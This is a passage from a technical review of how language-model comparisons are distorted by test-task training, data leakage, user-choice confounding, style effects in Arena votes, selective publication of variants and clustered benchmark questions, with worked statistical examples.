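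The version of the paper published in 2025 covers 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further tuning as assistants. Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so the study compares models from before and after November 2023. It fits the equation

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise

where C is the computing power used in training, c is the level below which models only guess, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power.

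Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all 56 models further on the same data and tested them again. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, they used about 600,000 maths examples.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead as released (points) | Lead after equal training (points) |
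|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

On MMLU and GSM8K, the remaining half-point gap between newer and older models was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the extra training, as one would expect if the newer ones had already trained on similar tasks. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 scored well above Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families scored about the same for a given amount of computing power.

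Practice can also produce a gap of this size. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave copies of the older models the extra training, the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When both groups then received further training, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

These results don't rule out the possibility that newer models had also seen more of the test questions. To check, the researchers changed the question format. ARC and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model is never shown a list of options and its answer is the option it gives the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead in that format, but led by 11 to 12 points once the same questions listed their options. On MMLU, switching from multiple choice to cloze cut their lead from about 7 points to 0.8. Knowing the answers in advance should have helped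 in either format, so the lead probably came from skill at multiple-choice questions. A model that had seen the questions only as multiple choice could show the same pattern, but then further practice on other questions should not have removed its lead.

Training on 600,000 maths examples may teach a model mathematics as well as familiarise it with the test. The training could therefore have removed a real difference in mathematical ability along with the difference in practice, and the GSM8K result can't rule this out. This doubt doesn't apply to the cloze result for MMLU, where changing only the question format nearly eliminated the lead without any extra training.

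Equal additional training must also be large enough to offset earlier differences. If A has already trained on 100,000 examples and B on none, another 100,000 each leaves A with twice as many. This is harmless only if A gains almost nothing from the second 100,000, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state as an assumption. The additional training must also match the test. On MMLU Pro, equal training removed only about a third of the lead, possibly because the test questions have ten options and most of the training questions had four.

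### Later tests of equal practice

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training each model separately for each benchmark. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well pairs of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

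The extra training could have introduced a common bias of its own, so better agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are right. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt report some evidence against such a bias. For base models, success at predicting ordinary text before the extra training correlated well with benchmark rankings after it (τ = 0.78). The correlation was weaker for models already tuned to follow instructions (τ = 0.51). The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The method is hard to apply to the systems people most often compare, because some commercial providers don't easily allow outsiders to train their models further.

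The choice of practice material is another difficulty. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative needs no training set. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. For each benchmark question, it produces 32 responses and receives a reward for those that match the most common result.

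One study used this method to compare a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. The versions' published scores were 27 points higher on average, but the gap almost vanished after equal practice. Those scores came from the original papers, so part of the 27 points may be due to differences in how the tests were run. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead, which suggests that the method doesn't simply make all models equal.

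Practising on the test questions doesn't seem to defeat the method's purpose, since models did almost as well on a half of the benchmark that Wang and Heckel had held back. The method can fail when the most common answer is wrong. When Wang and Heckel skipped the practice question with a known answer, a small model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses to a set of clinical cases. Majority voting also doesn't suit programming tasks, because correct programs can differ.

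### Whether practice is part of a system's ability

A developer could object that any system becomes good at a task through practice, and that removing the effect of practice punishes good training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept much of this. They don't consider training on the test task malpractice, and compare it to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there, and the organisers did not respond by banning altitude training.

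In their causal diagram, practice is a mediator, one of the routes by which a newer model scores higher. They estimate that this route contributed 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, and find no significant effect of a model's date by any other route at equal computing power. A comparison of the finished systems should not adjust for a mediator. Practice becomes a confounder when the question is which model is better apart from its preparation.

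Suppose system A scores 70 and system B scores 62 as released, but after equal training A scores 74 and B scores 77. A is the better choice for a customer who will use the model unchanged, and B is better for a company that plans to train it further for the same task. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt also distinguish readiness for use from potential, and recommend reporting both.

Even for the customer, practice counts only if it helps with the customer's own tasks. Skill at picking one of four listed options is of little use to someone who asks open questions, and the cloze results suggest that much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from this skill. Practice at repairing software can help a software company, which has real repairs to make. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on how closely the test resembles the target mix.

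### Exposure as an experiment

Leaks raise no such question of legitimacy, but their effect on a score is hard to measure. Comparing a model's results on questions it has seen with its results on others is unreliable, because widely copied questions may also be easier or cover more familiar subjects. Comparing a model before and after it trains on test questions mixes the leak's effect with the other effects of training.

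*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids both problems by making exposure an experimental treatment. The study uses newly written tasks that no system can solve by skill alone, because each requires a private fact. A task might give a short Python program for filtering records, with the threshold left blank, and offer 3, 5, 7 and 9 as candidates. A private register links the task's code name to the correct value, which nothing in the task reveals.

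The experiment has the following steps:

1. A program inserts each of the four candidates and runs the result on hidden test data. Singh keeps a task only if one candidate passes every check and each of the others fails at least a quarter of them.
2. Each task forms a family with two rewritten versions that have the same correct value. One is a paraphrase, and the other renames the tables and columns or the data fields.
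3. Singh divides the families into halves A and B, balanced by program type and by the position of the correct answer.
4. Two copies of a model each receive an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights. Adapter A trains on the private facts for half A, and adapter B on those for half B. Both also train on the same background material.
5. Both copies attempt every family 16 times, and Singh subtracts the unexposed copy's success rate from the exposed copy's.

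The estimated effect is the average of these differences:

effect = (1/n) Σ (success rate when exposed − success rate when unexposed), summed over the n families

If adapter A's copy gets a family from half A right in 6 of 16 attempts and adapter B's copy does so in 4, that family contributes the difference, 12.5 percentage points. The task, its difficulty, the candidates, the hidden checks and the amount of training are the same for both copies. Each adapter was exposed to half of the families, so an adapter that was better in general would not create an effect.

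Singh ran the experiment with two models on database queries and Python programs, using 1,024 families of each:

| Model and tasks | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 2.8 to 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 5.7 to 8.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 9.9 to 11.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 3.0 to 5.6 |

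The unexposed copies did no better than chance, as expected if the private facts can't be worked out. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that exposure raises scores, but weak evidence of how much it raises them on ordinary benchmarks, where a model that already solves 95% of a test can gain at most 5 percentage points. The exposure was also unusually concentrated. Each informative record appeared 32 times in a short final round of training, whereas web text might contain a test question once among trillions of words.

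Singh attributes the variation between the four effects to the combination of benchmark and model, but the settings also varied. Gemma ran at a temperature of 1.8 on the database tasks, while every other combination ran at 0.7. The two largest effects came from the two combinations with the highest adapter scale, which controls how strongly the extra weights act. Singh trained only one adapter for each half in each combination, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

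If models do differ in how much they gain from a leak, equal exposure won't make a comparison fair. Let q be the share of a benchmark's instances to which a system was exposed, and e the average effect on those instances. Leaks then change A's lead over B by

q_A · e_A − q_B · e_B

When half of the instances have leaked to both systems, and leakage raises scores on those instances by 10.7 points for A and 3.2 points for B, A's lead grows by 0.5 × 10.7 − 0.5 × 3.2 = 3.75 points.

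### Searching the training data

Developers more often look for leaks by searching their training data for text that matches the benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 instances from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, and also for similar meanings.

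A search of this kind estimates q, the share of instances that leaked, while Singh's experiment estimates e, the effect of a leak. Neither is enough to correct a published score. A search needs access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have, and exact matching misses paraphrases and translations. Even a match doesn't show that the model learned anything from it. Singh's experiment can't show whether a released model saw a particular benchmark.

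*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) judges each matching method by whether models do better on the instances it flags. Its analysis covers seven models and 13 benchmarks, and the results depend on which text is matched. On HellaSwag and PIQA, two benchmarks of everyday reasoning, matches in the answer text were a better guide to which instances had helped the models. The search of the 1,535 training tasks left out reference answers, so it might have missed a leak of this kind. Better results on flagged instances don't prove that a leak caused them, because those instances may be easier for other reasons.

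### Rewriting the questions

An evaluator without access to the training data can reword the test problems and run the model again. If the model memorised the originals, its score should fall. *MathConstruct* (2025) applied this check to a benchmark of olympiad-style mathematics, using GPT-4o to rephrase the problems. Most models scored about the same on both versions. The exception was OpenAI's o1-mini, whose scores differed by 4.0 ± 3.6 points. With 12 models tested, one such difference could easily arise by chance, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of models. It would not have changed o1-mini's rank.

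A fall in the score has another possible cause, which is that the new questions are harder. Rewording can make a problem less clear, and new numbers can make the arithmetic longer. The fall is then the sum of two parts:

fall = lost memorisation + added difficulty

Systems that never saw the originals have nothing memorised to lose, so their fall measures the added difficulty. Suppose that A may have seen the original test and that a group of other systems certainly did not:

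| | Original | Rewritten | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 74 | 6 |
| Unexposed systems, average | 70 | 66 | 4 |

Of A's 6-point fall, 4 points come from added difficulty and 2 from losing the benefit of memorisation. An evaluator who looked only at A would have attributed all 6 points to memorisation, three times the correct amount. Easier questions can cause the opposite mistake. If A's score had stayed at 80 while the unexposed systems' scores rose by 3 points, A would have lost 3 points that it had gained from memorisation, without any visible fall.

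The subtraction assumes that rewriting affects the difficulty of the questions equally for every system. The effect may differ between strong and weak systems, especially near the top or bottom of the scale. *ConStat* (2024) therefore uses reference models to estimate how scores on the two versions relate, without assuming that the relation is linear. In its tests, slightly easier original questions were enough to make a plain comparison of averages falsely indicate memorisation.

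Good reference systems can be hard to find. Models from before a benchmark's release can't have trained on it, but they are often much weaker than the model being checked. If the reference systems did train on some of the questions, part of their own drop in score comes from lost memorisation, so the evaluator subtracts too much. The estimate can also be noisy. With 500 questions in each version and a single reference system at the average scores above, the 2-point estimate would have a standard error of about 4 points if the four scores were independent. Matching each question with its rewritten version would reduce this error.

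Memorisation can also survive rewriting and go undetected. In Singh's experiment, the average effect of exposure was 6.33 points on the original tasks and 6.28 on the paraphrases, so comparing the two would have revealed almost none of it. The effect was still 4.05 points when tables and fields were renamed. More thorough changes to the questions should expose more memorisation, but they are also more likely to change the difficulty.

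Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measure familiarity instead of trying to remove it. They had a language model rate 16,108 test instances for "atypicality", from common to unique, and for the knowledge and reasoning each one requires. An analyst can then check whether a system does well on hard questions only when they are of a common type. But a question's rating is the same for every system, so it can't show that one system saw the question in training and another did not.

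## Comparisons based on user choices and votes

A benchmark gives every system the same problems, even if some systems have been trained more on problems of that type. In everyday use, people choose which system gets each request, and their reasons can also affect the result. A programmer may save the hardest bugs for the model with the best reputation. A reader who likes short summaries may pick a model known for brevity and then rate its work highly. An average of logged outcomes therefore mixes differences between users and requests with differences between systems.

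### Harder requests and Simpson's paradox

Suppose that a company logs 2,000 coding requests and whether each one succeeded. Its programmers send most of the hard requests to system A and most of the easy ones to system B:

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 of 200 (90%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) |
| B | 680 of 800 (85%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |

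B leads by 18 points overall, but A leads by 5 points on the easy requests and by 10 on the hard ones. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because difficulty affects both the choice of system and the outcome, which makes it a confounder.

The company can correct for this by stratifying, which means calculating a success rate at each level of difficulty and then averaging the levels with the same weights for both systems:

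value of A = Σ P(d) · (A's success rate at difficulty d), summed over the levels d

Half of all requests were easy, so A's value is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70% and B's is 62.5%. A is better by 7.5 points. A's logged score was 12 points too low because it received harder requests, and B's was 13.5 points too high because it received easier ones.

Stratifying corrects only for what the company recorded. If programmers also send A the hardest of the hard requests, the corrected figures still understate A. The company also has to judge difficulty before the system starts work. The number of messages in a conversation is unsuitable, for example, because it depends partly on how well the system did, which makes it a mediator. Some reasons for a choice, such as a reader's taste, may not be recorded in the log at all. Collecting more logs reduces noise but does not remove the bias from these unrecorded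 factors.

### Logs, a small experiment and a simulator

In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis study how to compare models when some of the reasons for users' choices are hidden. They combine three sources of data. Large usage logs record each request, the model the user chose, its output and the outcome. A small experiment assigns each user a model at random. A simulator reruns any of the models on stored requests.

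Their main theorem states that the experiment and the simulator are together enough to determine a model's value for the whole target population:

value of model a = average over requests x of E[r(x, M)]

Here M is an output that the simulator draws from model a for request x, and r(x, m) is the average outcome in the experiment when request x received output m. The proof relies on the user's hidden traits being independent of the model, which is assigned at random. It also relies on those traits not affecting the output once the request and the model are fixed, which holds because the request is the model's only input. The people who judged a given output in the experiment are therefore a fair sample of the people who make that request, and the simulator gives the frequency of each output.

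Suppose that readers in the experiment rate short summaries 0.8 on average and long ones 0.6. If the simulator shows that model A writes short summaries 70% of the time and model B 20% of the time, A's value is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74 and B's is 0.64. A's usual customers are especially fond of short summaries, but their preference doesn't affect these values.

The theorem also requires that the simulator behave like the live models and that the experiment cover the outputs the simulator produces. People must judge the same output in the same way whether or not they chose the model, and the requests in the experiment must represent the target population. The result applies only to single exchanges. In a longer conversation, the user's replies reflect hidden traits and influence later outputs, so the argument doesn't cover most work with agents.

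The simulator helps because the experiment is small. A rating of one model's output also provides information about similar outputs from the other models. A large enough experiment would not need the simulator, since the average outcome for each randomly assigned group would already be unbiased.

The logs can reduce the error of the estimates, but the comparison's validity does not depend on them. Jin and Syrgkanis tested six families of estimator, which use the logs in different ways, on 20 summarisers and 48 difficult news articles. They measured regret, the average loss from using the model an estimator recommends for each article instead of the best model. The table gives each family's average rank over 48 settings and how far its regret exceeded that of the best family in each setting.

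| Estimator | Use of the logs | Average rank | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pools them with the experiment, which also sets their weight | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Takes all outcomes from them | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | None | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Starts from their prediction and corrects it with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Starts from their prediction and corrects it with pooled data | 4.40 | 24.0% |
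| Representation-EXP | Learns from them which features of an output to consider | 5.62 | 77.6% |

The logs were more useful when there were few experimental results. With 2,000 log entries and 20 experimental results, EXP-Only had a regret of 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that used the logs. With 200 experimental results, EXP-Only was slightly better, at 0.0121. A separate test with known true values showed a similar change. With 20,000 log entries, CVCI had the lowest regret at all six levels of confounding with 20 experimental results, but EXP-Only had the lowest at five of the six with 100.

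On a set of coding tasks, the best estimator depended on the definition of a good outcome. Representation-EXP did well when the score mostly reflected features such as the size of a code change, but it did worse than the methods that use logged outcomes once the weight on fixing the bug passed about 0.25. Most of these differences were tiny, with the best estimator's lead in regret below 0.0015 in 20 of the 25 combinations tested.

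OBS-Only's second place on the summaries is poor evidence that confounded logs are safe to use alone. Both the logs and the experiment were simulated by resampling one stored set of outputs, with four artificial types of user, and real logs may be much more biased. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial.

Arena, a company that publishes leaderboards based on real use, runs such trials on a large scale. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, randomly assigns a model to each user's session. Users gave it about 160,000 tasks in one week. Arena scores each model by comparing the outcomes of its sessions with the average across all the models, using signals such as whether users approved the result.

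Even with random assignment, a comparison can be confounded if the score leaves out some sessions. One of Agent Arena's signals originally measured how quickly a model recovered from an error at the command line. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the signal covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong, so a model that made no errors got no credit. Each model's behaviour determined which of its sessions counted, so the counted sessions were not comparable between models. In October 2026, Arena switched to counting failures per command. It had made a similar change in September to a score for how well models respond to corrections.

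### Votes between anonymous models

Arena's best-known leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena reports that its users had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the rankings count only votes cast while the models' names are hidden, and exclude votes on pairs that users picked themselves. This prevents confounding by people's choice of model.

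The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength β such that

ln(odds that A beats B) = β_A − β_B

The leaderboard then rescales the strengths. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

Random pairing doesn't make the voters or their prompts representative of other uses, and some prompts appear many times. Users' choices of model can also affect the votes indirectly. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which users pick the model, into battles between two random models. Models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier replies in the chat. This would more often benefit organisations whose models people often choose for direct chats. Since May, Arena has counted these votes but added a term to the regression to account for the advantage.

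### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters may reward an answer for being long or neatly laid out as well as for its content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, describes a way to adjust for this by adding four style terms to the model:

ln(odds that A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists, and the γ terms measure how much voters respond to each. For length, z is a rescaled version of

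(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative, so an extra 20 tokens counts for much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. None of the other three exceeded 0.031. One unit of the rescaled length difference therefore multiplied the odds of winning by e^0.249, or about 1.28. Adjusting for all four features changed some ranks considerably, both overall and on hard prompts:

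| Model | Overall, before → after | Hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar adjustment to an automatic test. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a baseline model, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of each instruction. They then set the length term to zero to predict how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

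Before the adjustment, the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. After the adjustment, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the win rate of an older version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, from 15.8% to 30.2%, moving it up 20 places. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking increased from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

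Developers can still influence the adjusted score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports moving one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the length requested in its instructions. A developer could also cut answers short wherever its model does badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. To guard against this, Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large length effects.

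### Whether style is a confounder or a mediator

LMSYS treats length as a possible confounder but concedes that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator, which is the better description because the model determines how long its answer is. Adjusting for length therefore changes the question from which model voters prefer to which one they would prefer if both wrote equally long answers.

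The adjusted question makes sense if the judge's preference for length is a mistake. AlpacaEval serves as a cheap substitute for human votes, and the adjustment brought its ranking closer to one based on unadjusted human votes. This suggests that the AI judge valued length more than people do. There is no similar outside standard for checking human votes. A voter who likes clear headings or a thorough explanation has a real preference, and there is no obvious reason to remove it from a leaderboard of preferences.

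Longer answers also tend to contain more content. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Suppose that A leads B by 0.5 in log-odds, a win rate of 62%, and that the regression attributes 0.3 of this to length. The adjusted lead is 0.2, or 55%. If half of that 0.3 comes from useful explanations, A's lead without padding is 0.35, or 59%, which is between the original and adjusted figures. To measure how much of the effect comes from length itself, an evaluator would have to vary the length of answers while keeping their content the same. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was only observational, and it planned to run randomised trials.

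*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published under the leaderboard's later name, LMArena, also adjusts for the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer. In August 2025, Arena found that style had different effects on its web search leaderboard and went back to showing unadjusted scores there by default. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes an optional setting that factors in the accuracy of the models' claims, which voters may miss, with a default weight of 25%. Both that weight and the decision to remove the effect of style are choices about what to measure.

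### Publishing the best of several variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

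If several equally strong variants are scored with normally distributed errors, the highest score will exceed their true strength on average by about 0.56 standard errors for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, the expected gains are about 6, 15 and 20 points.

When a developer tests several variants and uses their scores to choose which one to publish, the resulting bias comes from selection, not confounding. Each variant's score is unbiased before that choice, because voters compare it with random opponents without knowing its name. The number of variants doesn't influence any individual vote, so it isn't a confounder, even though it differs between developers and affects the published score. Scoring the chosen variant only on new votes, collected in the same way, would remove the bias.

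Variants usually differ in true strength, and part of the gain is then real. If their true strengths have a standard deviation of τ, the best of N scores exceeds the average variant by about c · √(τ² + σ²), and a share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of this is real. With τ and σ both 10 and ten variants, the chosen one scores about 22 points above average, of which 11 are real and 11 are luck. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* defends this real gain on the grounds that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

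Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. The entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the error bars overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but noise alone is enough for selection to raise the published score. With error bars of about ±21 points, publishing the better of two identical entries would gain about 6 points on average. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

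The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on a spread the researchers chose, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. By the formula above, a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, while a gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a total spread of about 65. With thousands of votes per variant, most of that larger spread would have to come from real differences between the variants.

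LMArena adds that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If the early votes stay in the average, an 11-point bias would shrink to about 5.5 points after another 3,000 votes and to 1 point after 30,000. New votes don't help if the developer releases a different version from the one voters rated. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entry was a version customised to appeal to voters, and LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer.

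### Unequal sampling and the current rules

Some models also appeared in far more battles than others. Singh and colleagues found that single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest share for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Extra votes narrow a model's error bar without raising its expected score, and LMArena reweights them to allow for unequal sampling.

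The larger concern is that developers can train on the prompts they receive. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. In their training experiments, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same advantage from practice on MMLU. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain may differ with human voters.

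Singh and colleagues asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, include neither. Developers may still test several unreleased variants and withdraw them, though they can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun. A score based on votes from before a model's release stays "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. A developer that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model that was tested. The rules don't require anyone to publish the number of variants tested, so readers can't calculate how much of a preliminary score might be luck.

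## Similar problems and overconfident error bars

The error bars on Arena's scores are right only if the votes are independent, which they nearly are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) allowed for correlation between votes on the same prompt, and the variance grew by less than 0.1% for 99% of model pairs, because few votes share a prompt. Benchmark questions are often more closely related. A reading test may ask ten questions about every passage, and a maths test may contain the same problem in ten languages.

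### What a group of similar questions is worth

An evaluator who has seen a system's answers to a few questions about a passage can partly predict its other answers about that passage, so those add less information than answers about new passages would.

The intra-cluster correlation, r, measures how strongly results within a cluster go together. It is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between clusters:

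r = between-cluster variance / (between-cluster variance + within-cluster variance)

Results in the same cluster are unrelated when r = 0, and a system gets either all of a cluster's questions right or all of them wrong when r = 1.

If each result has variance σ², two results from the same cluster have a covariance of rσ². The average of m results from one cluster combines m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so its variance is

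[mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) · [1 + r(m − 1)]

If the questions were independent, the variance of the average score would be σ²/m. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + r(m − 1), a factor called the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Error bars grow by the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

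With r = 0.3 and ten questions per passage, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, so the ten questions are about as informative as 2.7 unrelated ones. Even an unlimited number of questions about one passage would be only as informative as 1/r, or about 3.3, unrelated questions.

When clusters differ in size, analysts often use the average size for m, but it can be too low. The exact value is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of questions. If one passage has 19 questions and another has one, the exact value is 362/20 = 18.1, while the average is 10. At r = 0.3, the design effect is then 6.1 instead of 3.7.

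Clustering can be extreme when a program generates the questions. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) turned 118 expert rules for maintaining industrial equipment into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. Results on questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.90, so the questions from each rule provide no more information than 1/0.90, or about 1.1, independent questions. The whole benchmark is equivalent to about 130 independent questions. The top three models scored within a point of each other, and rule-level tests could not distinguish them.

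### Standard errors that allow for clusters

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a standard method from the social sciences to language-model benchmarks. The clustered standard error of a system's average score s̄ is

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j≠i (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions and s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c. For each pair of different questions in the same cluster, the triple sum adds the product of their deviations from the average score. If the average is 0.8, two wrong answers add (−0.8) × (−0.8) = 0.64, two right answers add 0.04, and one of each subtracts 0.16. When results within clusters are unrelated, these products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. When results within clusters always agree, each cluster counts as a single observation.

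Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has school maths problems in ten languages. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors gives the design effect, which is used to calculate the effective number of questions in the last column.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Effective questions |
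|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective number of independent questions is about a third of RACE-H's. DROP asks about 16 questions per passage on average, compared with about three in RACE-H. Results for questions on the same passage are also more strongly correlated in DROP, at roughly 0.5 compared with 0.1, if the average number of questions per passage is a good enough guide.

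MGSM is easier to work through because all its clusters are the same size. Its 2,500 questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages. The ratio of clustered to unclustered standard errors is 1.88, which gives a design effect of 1.88², or about 3.5. Solving 1 + 9r = 3.53 gives a within-cluster correlation of r ≈ 0.28, and 2,500/3.53 is about 707 effective questions. A 95% interval of ±1.7 points calculated without clustering should be ±3.2.

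The same numbers can help in planning a larger test. Translating the 250 problems into ten more languages would double the number of questions, but if the correlation stayed the same, the effective number would rise only from 707 to about 787. Writing 250 new problems in the original ten languages would double the effective number to about 1,414.

To compare two systems on the same questions, Miller recommends working with the differences between their scores. Let d_ic be A's score minus B's on question i in cluster c, and d̄ the average difference. Then

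SE_paired, clustered = (1/n) √[Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄)]

The sum already includes the ordinary variance, because i and j can be the same question. For each cluster, the sum over i and j equals the square of the cluster's total deviation from d̄.

In an invented example, Miller gives one model 75.3% on MGSM and another 78.0%, each with an ordinary standard error of 0.9 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives the gap a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the second model's 2.7-point lead looks statistically significant. But the paired, clustered standard error is 1.7 points, and the 95% interval for the gap (first model minus second) runs from −6.1 to +0.7, which includes zero.

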